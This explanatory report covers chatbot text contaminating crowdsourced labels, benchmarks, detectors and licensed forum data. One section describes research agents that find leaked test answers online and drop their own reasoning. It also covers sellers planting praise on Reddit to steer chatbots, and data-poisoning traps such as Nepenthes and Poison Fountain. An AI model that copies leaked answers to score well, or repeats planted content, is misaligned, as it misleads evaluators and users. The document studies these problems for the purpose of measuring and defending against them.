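*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for agreement between workers that copying from a chatbot can't explain. Older methods reward workers who agree with one another, so two people copying from the same chatbot get high scores. The new method has a chatbot label the same items, then compares workers only within groups of items that the chatbot labeled the same way.

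Suppose the chatbot calls 100 comments toxic, and careful readers would call 80 of them toxic and 20 harmless. Here is how three pairs of workers would do on these comments:

| Pair of workers | Labels match on the same comment | Labels match on two different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| Two people copying the chatbot | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A careful reader and a copier | 80% | 80% | 0 |

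The score is the first percentage minus the second. The 68% is the chance that two careful readers' labels match by luck, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. Copiers score zero because they call every comment in this group toxic. The careful readers score well because they disagree with the chatbot about the same 20 comments.

Real workers are less consistent, and a chatbot may give a different label when someone asks again. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some workers in existing datasets with simulated cheats, who either copied GPT-4's labels, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. In a dataset where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, a genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time under the new method, compared with 65% to 70% under the older ones. On labels for hateful comments, the figure was 85% for the new method and 84% for the best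 older one.

The method works best when the requester uses the same chatbot as the cheats. It can't reliably catch someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The simulations treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have been cheating already. Better chatbots would also leave a smaller difference to measure, because careful readers would disagree with them less often. If those readers disagreed with the chatbot on only 2 of the 100 comments, their score would fall from 32 points to 4.

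### Expert judges

Experts use chatbots too. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, which researchers can use as a human standard for testing AI reviewers. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found that current GPT and Claude models drew 62% of their criticisms at least partly from a paper's appendix. Among reviewers for the 2021 to 2024 conferences, the share was 8.4%. It rose to 27.6% in the reviews posted in 2026 for the 2027 conference.

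If chatbots caused the whole increase, the correction used for detectors gives (27.6 − 8.4) / (62 − 8.4), or 36%, as a rough estimate of their share of the criticisms. That may be too high, because the papers the models reviewed had appendices of at least 15 pages, while the minimum for papers in the older human reviews was 10, and long appendices probably attract more criticism from any reviewer. Some reviewers may also have checked a chatbot's point and agreed with it. But anyone who now tests AI reviewers against these reviews will give extra credit to models that criticize the appendix.

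### Tests that need new human questions

A test built like *FreshStack* needs a steady supply of new questions with accepted answers. Stack Overflow now receives fewer than 1,000 questions a month, so the same method would produce very few test questions today. Han and colleagues found that the remaining questions are also harder on average, so a model's score on a regularly refreshed test could fall even if the model had not changed.

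Nie and colleagues' test, UQ, avoids both the shortage and the need for reference answers by using old questions that nobody has answered. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange communities and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes to show interest. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question, and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear and solvable and how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right. Filtering on these judgments left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500.

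With no reference answers, UQ relies on a language model to screen each proposed answer in three steps:

1. The model reads only the answer, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question. This catches answers that miss the point.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model rechecks its verdict several times at each step, and the answer must pass every time. People with relevant expertise, or the person who asked the question, then check the answers that pass.

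The researchers tested the screening on 500 exam questions with known answers. In the most precise version, which required two models to approve an answer, only 40% of the approved answers were correct, and the screen rejected three quarters of all correct answers. The screening did worse on the unanswered questions. A simpler version with one model approved answers to 144 of them. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to 10. Some of the other answers cited references that don't exist.

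The automatic screen can't reliably rank models either. When Nie and colleagues used six versions of it to rank the same models, four different models came first, depending on the version. The team therefore ranks models by the number of answers people have confirmed. The tests used models from 2025, and today's would surely solve more of the questions, but a model that answers better isn't always better at checking answers. In the tests, o3 gave fewer correct answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was better at judging other models' answers.

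UQ has no reference answers to contaminate, but models influenced which questions it contains. The filter removed any question for which o4-mini estimated that GPT-4o's answer had more than a 40% chance of being right. It was therefore likely to remove questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly but convincingly, which are useful for finding out when chatbots mislead people. The human checkers could also consult chatbots.

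The researchers have about 7,000 other candidate questions, enough to replace the set some 14 times. They say they may also paraphrase confirmed model answers and post them on Stack Exchange where the site's rules allow it. Those answers would be correct, but someone later collecting human-written answers could mistake them for human work.

### Models that search the web during a test

A model that can search the web may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in research agents, programs that search and read many pages before answering. It distinguishes three levels of exposure: the agent's search returns sites that host the test, the agent opens a page with the question but no answer, or it opens a page with both.

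Researchers tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions, many of which exam-preparation sites and forums had copied. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical entrance-exam questions, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 97% of those questions right. In one case it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

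Wang and colleagues report that exposure raised scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its search turned up no suspicious sites. With so few questions, that gap could easily be chance, and the agent found a page with the full answer for only three of the 149. The effect may be larger where answers are easier to find. Web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, but it is unknown how much of that gain came from copied answers rather than useful reading.

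Agents can also pick up planted opinions. Suppose a test asks which magnesium supplement users recommend, and a seller has posted praise for its own brand on Reddit to influence chatbots. An agent that repeats the praise would fail if a pharmacist wrote the reference answer, but it would get full marks if the testers took the reference answer from the same upvoted thread. Wang and colleagues' medical questions have fixed answers, so their results don't show how often this happens.

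Testers can run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without the pages that give away the answers, and read their search logs. A frozen collection of old pages would also exclude recent planted posts, but it couldn't test whether an agent finds current information. Reading logs takes work, and automatic checks miss some cases. Wang and colleagues' program for spotting pages with full answers found 83% of the cases that people had identified in one question set.

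### What testers can do

Text from before November 2022 is nearly free of chatbot writing, but models have probably trained on it if it was online. Ghosh and colleagues treated reviews from the 2021 to 2024 conferences as human, and compared them with model reviews of newer papers because the old papers and their reviews had been public for years. Reviewers wrote some of the human sample in 2023, so they may have used chatbots. Unpublished text from before November 2022 would avoid both problems, but there is little of it, and outsiders couldn't check a test that kept it secret.

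The most direct way to stop annotators from using chatbots is to supervise them, either in a laboratory or online. Weaker measures on crowd platforms can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and at least 27% of participants still seemed to have used a chatbot.

Cost limits how much supervision is practical. To distinguish a model that agrees with people 80% of the time from one that agrees 82%, a tester needs roughly 3,000 labels, or fewer if both models tend to make mistakes on the same items. At a minute per label, that is about 50 hours, which many research groups could afford. Expert reviews that take several hours each would be far more expensive. A small group of annotators also can't represent as many kinds of people as a crowd.

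Some answers don't need a human judge. A program can run a pandas fix on a file of dates and check that 03/04/2024 comes out as 3 April. The check works whether a person or a model wrote the fix, although the person who writes the check must know the right result. A program can't check whether an explanation suits a beginner, or whether someone should accept a divorce settlement. A test limited to answers a program can check would leave out much of what people ask on forums.

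Statistical correction can sometimes recover the human score from contaminated labels. If *q* is the share of labels that came from a chatbot, and *c* is how often the model agrees with that chatbot, then:

agreement with people = (observed score − *q* × *c*) / (1 − *q*)

Testers can estimate *c* by having the chatbot label the items themselves, but they rarely know *q*. The table applies the formula to the example in which 30% of labels came from the chatbot.

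| Assumed share of chatbot labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| 30% (the true share) | 80.0% | 82.0% |

The correction puts the models in the right order only if the tester assumes a share above 16%. The tester must also know which chatbot the workers used, because model A might agree with a different chatbot much less often. Supervised annotators could relabel a random sample of the items to help estimate the share. If the sample is large enough to tell the two models apart, the tester can rank them on those labels alone.

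## Can model output be filtered out of a dataset?

A tester can have people check a few thousand labels, but a developer with a million forum comments needs a program to do it. Suppose 3% of the comments are model output, Pangram's figure for Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, and the developer deletes every comment a detector flags. If the detector catches 80% of model output and has a false positive rate of 1%, it removes 24,000 of the 30,000 model-written comments and 9,700 of the 970,000 human ones. Of the 966,300 comments left, 6,000 (0.6%) are model output.

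With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the developer would lose 97 human comments, but 0.6% of the remaining comments would be model output. The false positive rate mostly determines how much human writing the filter removes, and the detection rate determines how much model output it misses. If about 40% of a site's answers are model output, as may be the case on Quora, a filter that catches 80% of them leaves a dataset that is 12% model output, and a filter that catches 97% leaves one that is 2% model output.

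### Long texts and new models

The best commercial detectors reach these rates on long texts. Visokay and colleagues measured the 0.01% rate for Pangram 4 on old web pages. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports 19 evaluations on complete model-written documents, in which Pangram 4 caught 97% on average. It did worse on one set of model-written peer reviews (76%) and on 200 texts altered to look human (79%).

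Detectors also lag behind new chatbots. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test in which several models each wrote 100 scientific abstracts. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as entirely human. A later version, from May 2026, did much better, presumably because Pangram had added GPT 5.4's output to its training data. If a detector missed 66% of the model output among the million comments, 2% of the filtered set would still be model output. The newest posts are the most likely to come from a chatbot the detector wasn't trained on, so a developer should keep the unfiltered collection and scan it again later.

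### Short comments

Most forum comments are short, and detectors judge short texts badly. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate falls from 72% to 32% on texts of 50 words. Another detector, RADAR, appears to improve on short texts only because it also flags 61% of the human ones.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain what goes wrong when a developer sets a threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. A detector's scores vary more on short texts. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at length *n* is:

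false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

Here *n*₀ is the length at which the developer set the threshold, *z* is the threshold's distance above the human average in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. If 1% of human texts of length *n*₀ exceed the threshold, *z* is 2.33. On texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12% of human texts exceed it.

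Janga and Zhan tested the detector Binoculars on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with model output from two small open models. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens flagged 17% of those of 50 tokens (a little under 40 words) and 29% of those of 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 22% of model output at 50 tokens. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, however, reports that Binoculars was stable at all lengths, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the texts and settings.

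Here is what these rates would do to the million comments:

| Detector | Catches | Wrongly flags | Model-written comments deleted | Human comments deleted | Human share of deletions | Model output left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 80% | 1% | 24,000 | 9,700 | 29% | 0.6% |
| Same, with fewer false positives | 80% | 0.01% | 24,000 | 97 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Pangram 4, complete documents | 97% | 0.01% | 29,100 | 97 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
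| Fast-DetectGPT, 50 words | 32% | 1% | 9,600 | 9,700 | 50% | 2.1% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 22% | 5% | 6,600 | 48,500 | 88% | 2.5% |

In the last row, the developer throws away seven human comments for each model-written one and still keeps most of the model output. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector give no verdict at text lengths where it catches too little model output. When they required a detection rate of 80%, none of their three detectors could give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens.

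Deleting only text that two detectors both flag protects more human writing than relying on one. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Binoculars make nearly independent mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million old English-language pages, both flagged 5,278, or 0.3%. But the two also miss different model-written texts. Based on the detectors' results on the RAID benchmark, requiring both to flag a text would catch only about 58% of model output, compared with 72% or 73% for either alone.

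### Whose writing the filter deletes

Detectors mistake some groups' writing for model output more often than others'. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. On average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, and 98% of them were flagged by at least one detector, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

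The detectors probably flagged the human-written TOEFL essays because people writing in a second language tend to choose common words, which makes their text more predictable. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to improve the essays' word choices, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them.

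Newer evidence is more mixed. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used about 105,000 manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT to test thirteen openly available detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.0% (Binoculars) to 100%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% after professional editors had improved the English. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 17% before editing and 8% after. The effect of polishing the English therefore depends on how the detector works, and foreign-sounding mistakes don't fully explain the bias. The extreme rates are largely due to the researchers' use of one threshold for all thirteen detectors, and a developer could choose a better one for each. The study also included no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors.

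The direction of the bias can change with the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, says its detector treats native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words. Most Reddit comments are shorter than that. The same paper says the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for model output is anecdotal.

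The effect on a dataset depends on how much more often the detector wrongly flags second-language writers than everyone else. Suppose second-language writers contribute 10% of the human comments. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of their comments and 0.5% of everyone else's, their share after filtering is 9.6%. At the 2023 detectors' rate of 61%, and 1% for everyone else, their share would be 4%.

The bias could return if developers also filter out text edited by chatbots. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, almost never labelled pre-ChatGPT university application essays "AI", but that their false positive rates were much higher when the label "mixed" was also counted. A developer who wants to exclude chatbot-polished comments has to use the "mixed" label, and people writing in a second language have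 the most reason to ask for polishing.

### Scoring a whole collection

Single comments are hard to judge, but errors partly cancel out over thousands of them. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, therefore score a whole batch of text. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of word sequences drops off among the rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. Model output should show less variety, a steeper drop and less disagreement. The score is the distance from text known to predate chatbots:

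*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* holds the batch's three measurements, *μ* holds their averages in the old text, and Σ holds their variances and how they vary together. If the measurements were unrelated, a batch that was 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the averages would score √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. When two measurements tend to move together, Σ keeps the score from counting the same change twice. The developer then deletes the batches with the highest scores until the rest looks like old text.

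The method needs no examples of model output, which is useful when nobody knows which chatbots a forum's users paste from, but its tests were tiny. The main one used collections of 20 documents, which the researchers assembled from a handful of clean sentences and some deliberately repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the collections by contamination with a correlation of 0.93, worse than the 0.97 for vocabulary alone. In another test, the researchers mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% model output or repetitive filler, trained a small model on it, and asked for the facts. The model recalled nearly all of them without any filtering, so deleting batches could barely improve recall. Deleting 75% of the batches also removed some of the facts.

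Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their score with the obvious alternative of running Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT on each document and averaging the results. Computing time is another obstacle. The three language models need 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, although graphics chips would cut this a lot.

Another collection-level method, the Alpha estimator, is based on how often certain adjectives appear. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested it on computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written by people. It attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of review papers to models, while Pangram flagged none. Some kinds of human writing can collectively resemble model output, so any such score needs to be compared with one for old text of the same kind, such as old r/legaladvice posts when measuring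 r/legaladvice.

These methods can help a developer decide which boards to collect from, but they can't identify individual comments written by a model. A middle option is to pool each account's comments. Janga and Zhan calculate that one simple detector needs about 1,000 tokens to catch 80% of model output at a 5% false positive rate, which is the length of twenty 50-token comments. Pooling works for bots that post only model output. It works less well for people who occasionally paste in a chatbot's reply, and the users La Cava and colleagues caught had written most of their comments themselves.

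### Watermarks

A watermark makes detection easier by changing how the chatbot writes. In the best-known design, the chatbot uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green words and check whether they appear more often than in human writing, where they make up about half the words.

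A person has about a 0.3% chance of writing a 50-token comment with 35 or more green tokens. For 140 or more out of 200, the same proportion, the chance is less than one in ten million. The false positive rate therefore follows from theory, as Janga and Zhan point out, and there is no reason for it to be higher for people writing in a second language. Short comments are still hard to classify. So are answers that allow little choice of wording, because a chatbot recommending `dayfirst=True`, for example, can't substitute a green token.

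The main weakness of watermarking is that the model's maker has to add the watermark and let others test for it. Janga and Zhan also ran a watermark test on text from their two open models, which had no watermark, and it flagged that text exactly as often as human text. People who run a downloaded model can leave the watermark out, and rewriting a watermarked text weakens the watermark. If the watermarked chatbots wrote half of the model output among the million comments and the test caught all of that half, contamination would fall from 3% to 1.5%.

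### Signed records

A signed provenance record is meant to certify text when someone writes it. The writing software computes a short code from the text, adds the date and the name of the tool, and signs the result with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the record is genuine and the text is unchanged. Camera makers and software companies already attach such records to images under the C2PA standard.

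Records of a text's origin are harder to use for forum posts because people copy plain text, which leaves the record behind. A missing record therefore doesn't show who wrote a comment. Such records are more promising for certifying human writing. A forum's text editor could sign a statement that someone typed a reply over six minutes and pasted nothing. The statement could still mislead, since a person can retype a chatbot's answer, but doing that thousands of times is slow unless a program imitates the typing. The large forums don't attach such records to posts, so there is no collection of signed comments for testing a filter.

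### Keeping only old text

The cleanest way to filter out model output is by date, since forums date each post and little model output was online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The main problem is that users can edit old posts, so the developer needs a copy from before then or a record of the edits.

Old text goes out of date, however, as Thomas and colleagues found with software flaws.

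A developer who wants recent posts can still use the date to skip the detector on older ones. Suppose 600,000 of the million comments are from before November 2022. All 30,000 model-written comments are then among the other 400,000. Running the first detector on only those 400,000 still removes 24,000 model-written comments, but it deletes 3,700 human comments instead of 9,700.

### What open datasets do

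The builders of the best-documented open datasets mostly filter for quality. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* team noticed signs of model output in its data but found no drastic harm from it. The published steps for *Olmo 3* include no check for whether a person or a model wrote the text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such filters let through. Some website owners who object to AI companies set traps for the programs that collect their pages. One trap, Nepenthes, serves an endless maze of pages written by a very simple program, which chooses each word based on the few before it. The researchers searched two of the Common Crawl archives behind FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page in the released dataset. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had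 scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

That score is correct, because the words are English and the filter checks only the language. One page in 443 million can't harm a model, but when the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, 69% of the pages from another trap, on a blogger's site, passed them. In a copy of those pages with new random text, 92% passed if the paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16% if they didn't.

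Fluent text with deliberate mistakes more closely resembles a chatbot's wrong answers. The service Poison Fountain produces such text and code to spoil training data. Three members of the research team found defects, such as inverted logic, in 66.5% of a sample of its code. The filters for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, accepted 93.6% of the code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. On prose, *DataComp-LM*'s quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's pages but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The complete *DataComp-LM* process still rejected nearly all of the prose, mainly because of a rule about words without letters. That rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often.

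Outsiders can at least inspect open datasets. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, and every search took under two seconds. They were looking for harmful content, but the same index could find pages where someone pasted in a chatbot's apology that it is only a language model. Such a search would take little effort, but it would find only text from users careless enough to leave the apology in.

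### Deleting or counting for less

A developer can also keep doubtful text and give it less weight in training, as Drayson and colleagues did in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. This requires the detector's score to be an accurate probability, so the researchers adjusted their detector, which was overconfident, as most neural networks are. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for a filter that assigns each item a weight between 0 and 1. The filter learns from items already labelled good or bad, and someone scraping a forum doesn't have those labels.

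A reasonable weight for a flagged comment is the probability that a person wrote it. The table above suggests that weighting is most useful when this probability is not close to 0% or 100%. With Pangram 4 on long texts, it is 0.3%, so the developer may as well delete flagged comments. With Binoculars on 50-token comments, it is 88%, so flagged comments should count almost in full. Weighting makes a real difference with Fast-DetectGPT at 50 words, where people wrote half of the flagged comments. These probabilities assume that 3% of all comments are model output, and they change with that share.

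### Is filtering for quality enough?

For training a general-purpose model, the accuracy of a text may matter more than who wrote it. Kang and colleagues improved their models by training them partly on web pages that a model had rephrased, so deleting every comment that a chatbot had tidied could remove useful text. A filter that ran the code in programming answers would catch many of the wrong ones, whoever wrote them.

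Existing quality filters don't remove model output, and they may favour it. If a forum's chatbot replies passed *DataComp-LM*'s classifier as often as Poison Fountain's prose did, and its human comments passed as often as ordinary web pages did, model output would rise from 3% of the text to 10.5% after filtering. Chatbot replies may score differently, but the classifier's examples of good text included chatbot replies, so it is probably biased in their favour.

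For some purposes, a quality filter can't replace a check on authorship. A researcher studying how people write needs human text even if it is clumsy, and a test needs reference answers that didn't come from the kind of model it scores. Authorship also matters when a comment is valuable because it describes the writer's own experience. A chatbot can write a well-organised account of a custody dispute that never took place, with accurate details about how such disputes work, and a quality filter would correctly give it a high score.

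## What do AI companies get when they license a platform's data?

Since 2024, Google and OpenAI have paid Reddit and Stack Overflow for direct access to records that show which account posted a comment and when. A detector has only the comment's wording to go on. The records make it much easier to date a text and follow later changes to it, but no published term of these deals guarantees that a person wrote it.

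### The deals

For most of its history, Reddit let anyone copy its posts for free. Researchers collected millions of comments through its API, which lets programs request data. In April 2023, Reddit announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, argued that Reddit shouldn't give valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

The first big licences followed in January 2024. Reddit disclosed them a month later in its prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before it first sells shares. The contracts were worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reported. Reddit did not name the customers in the prospectus. It told investors that its content was "a foundational part" of how developers had trained many of the leading language models.

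Google announced its deal on 22 February 2024, the day the prospectus came out. Neither company gave a price, but Reuters had reported about $60 million a year. Three years at that rate would total $180 million, leaving $23 million of the $203 million for other customers.

OpenAI followed with a broader deal on 16 May 2024, according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a summary of Reddit's announcements and filings. OpenAI got Reddit's content for ChatGPT and new products, Reddit got OpenAI's models to build features with, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit. The commonly cited value of the deal, about $70 million a year, is an estimate by the trade site Search Engine Land. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also a large shareholder in Reddit, with a stake that Robison (2024) put at 8.7%, potentially worth around $435 million. OpenAI said that its chief operating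 officer had led the deal and that its independent directors had approved it.

Stack Overflow made deals with the same two buyers, Google Cloud in February 2024 and OpenAI in May. Both use a paid service called OverflowAPI, and OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow when ChatGPT draws on its posts. The companies did not publish prices.

### What Reddit earns, and until when

Reddit reports its licence fees within "other revenue", which also includes products it sells directly to users. According to mythos.one, that category rose from $114.7 million in 2024 to $140.0 million in 2025, and reached $130.0 million in the first nine months of 2026. The two press figures for Google and OpenAI total $130 million a year, which is compatible with Reddit's accounts.

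Reddit's other revenue grew 8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat, and 35% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit had announced no new licences in between, so the faster growth may have come from products for users or from rising fees under the existing deals.

On 30 September 2026, customers still owed Reddit $62.4 million under long-term contracts, most of them for licensing, according to its third-quarter filing. Reddit expected $30.5 million of that in 2027.

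These numbers give a clue about when the deals end, which neither Google nor OpenAI has announced. The other $31.9 million is almost exactly a quarter of $130 million, which fits if Reddit expects it in the last three months of 2026. If both licences run for three years, Google's from January 2024 and OpenAI's from mid-May 2024, Google would owe about $5 million for January 2027 and OpenAI about $26 million for the months up to mid-May. That adds up to $31 million, close to the $30.5 million in the filing.

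The match could be a coincidence, because the fees come from press reports and accounting rules let companies leave some contracts out of the total, including short ones. But if Google's licence had lasted only two years, it would have ended in January 2026, yet Reddit's other revenue rose from $36 million to about $39 million that quarter. Unless Reddit renewed the licence without announcing it, it probably runs into early 2027. Either way, Reddit has little licensing income under contract beyond mid-2027.

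### What the buyer receives

Reddit gives buyers continuous access to its API and also transfers data to them every quarter. Google and Reddit both describe the API's content as real-time and structured.

If someone posts the reply about `dayfirst=True` on Reddit, a web crawler saves the whole page. The API instead returns the comment as labelled fields: the text, the account, the time of posting to the second, the comment it answers, the score, and the time of the last edit, if any.

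Much of this is also visible on the page, and a careful scraper can recover it. The licence mainly saves the buyer that work and keeps the copy up to date. Reddit has said that it automatically notifies licensees when users delete posts, so that the licensees can delete their copies. Someone who scraped the same thread would not be notified.

The dates are the most useful field for separating human text from model output. Reddit held over 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, when users were adding about 7.5 million a day. At that rate, they had written roughly 3 billion since ChatGPT's release, so about 13 billion date from before it. The buyer can also use the edit times to exclude old comments that somebody has since changed.

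Account names help with newer comments, because a buyer who receives all the data can easily pool each account's comments before running a detector. The buyer can also spot an account that has posted every four minutes for a week.

The quarterly transfer may be better for training than the live feed, because Reddit and its moderators have had time to remove spam and bought votes, but a chatbot that answers questions about this morning's football match needs the live feed.

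Reddit doesn't license its best evidence about bots. Its published policy limits licensing to public content, which protects users' privacy but also keeps buyers from learning which accounts share an internet address or whether a user typed or pasted a comment. Votes are a partial exception, since buyers get the public score. But Reddit deliberately blurs the scores it displays to confuse people who sell votes, and neither the Google nor the OpenAI announcement mentions better vote data.

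The price helps explain why nobody checks each item. Reddit users added about 8.7 million posts and comments a day in 2023, or 3.2 billion a year. Google's reported $60 million a year comes to about 2 cents for each new item, even if none of it pays for the archive. At $12 an hour, 2 cents pays for six seconds of a person's time.

### What the terms say about authorship

Google's announcement praised Reddit for its authentic human conversations but did not guarantee their authenticity, and the contracts are secret. Reddit's standard developer terms provide the data "as is", without any warranty. Google and OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, but none of the three companies has said so.

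Reddit has no site-wide rule requiring human authorship, so it would be odd for the company to promise it. A user who pastes a chatbot's reply into a subreddit that allows this has broken no rule, and the licensed record of that reply will accurately show the account, the time to the second and the score.

Such records could be common. Pangram judged 11.6% of Reddit's opening posts to be model output and 98.1% of replies to be human. If those rates applied to the 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments that users wrote each day in 2023, up to 280,000 items a day in the feed, or about 3%, would be at least partly model output. The true number is uncertain because most comments are too short for Pangram to have scanned.

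Stack Overflow can offer more because it has banned chatbot answers since December 2022, and its moderators enforce the ban. This gives the company some basis for advertising "human-generated" answers to AI developers. But moderators miss some chatbot answers, and for part of 2023 the company told them to stop removing most of the answers they suspected.

A firm promise would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a licence guaranteed that no more than 2% of long replies were model output, and the buyer's detector flagged 3% of a sample. If the detector catches 80% of model output and has a false positive rate of 1%, the true share is 2.5% and Reddit has broken the contract. If the false positive rate is 2%, the true share is 1.3%, which is within the limit. The two sides would need to agree on a detector and its error rates for Reddit comments, and retest the detector whenever a new chatbot came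 out.

A more practical clause would cover what the platform can observe. Reddit could promise to label posts from accounts it knows are automated, report removals within a day, and give the reason for each one. A buyer could then delete what Reddit removed as spam but keep a good comment whose author only broke a rule about titles.

### Why bots are a smaller threat to Reddit's income than they seem

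Reddit presents itself as the human part of the internet. Reddit (2026) told investors in July that people were "craving real human perspective" as synthetic content flooded the web. If users and buyers stopped believing that people wrote Reddit's posts, the posts would lose what makes them worth more than other web text.

But licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026 Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else. If stricter rules against model output reduced activity enough to cost 1% of the advertising revenue, Reddit would need to earn about 18% more from everything else to make up the loss.

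Advertisers don't want to pay to show advertisements to bots, but they have less reason to object to a model-written post that real people read. A wedding story invented by a model can hold readers as long as a true one, and the advertisement next to it is worth just as much. The invented story is worthless to someone collecting human writing, so Reddit's advertisers and data customers want somewhat different things.

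Reddit's behaviour fits these incentives fairly well. The company says it removes spam and automated accounts in huge numbers, yet Huffman has declined to ban users from posting chatbot text. A more generous explanation is that a site-wide ban would need detectors, and the moderators of r/AskHistorians have already banned real people by mistake.

### Paying by use

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about their next licensing deals, and was considering switching to prices that rise as its content becomes more important to AI answers.

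Charging by use would appeal to Reddit because, under a flat fee, Google pays the same whether its AI answers draw on ten Reddit threads or ten million. But it would also let Reddit earn money from planted posts. Under a flat fee, Reddit earns nothing extra when a supplement seller plants praise for its own pills and a chatbot repeats it. If Reddit were paid for each citation and planted posts accounted for 5% of them, $3 million of a $60 million bill would be for disguised advertising. The buyer could refuse to pay for posts that Reddit later removes, which would at least give Reddit a reason to remove them.

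Citations are also an unstable basis for a price. By Semrush's count, ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of its answers in early August 2025 and in around 10% by mid-September. The analyst Kevin Indig attributed the fall to Google withdrawing a setting that let programs fetch 100 search results at once. If he is right, many of those citations depended on Google's search results and not only on the feed that OpenAI pays for, so a citation doesn't show that the buyer used the licensed copy.

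### The dispute with Google

Google is harder for Reddit to bargain with than OpenAI because its search engine sends Reddit many of its visitors. When Google announced the 2024 deal, it said the licence did not change how it used pages that its search crawler could already read, so it was paying for only one of its two sources of Reddit text.

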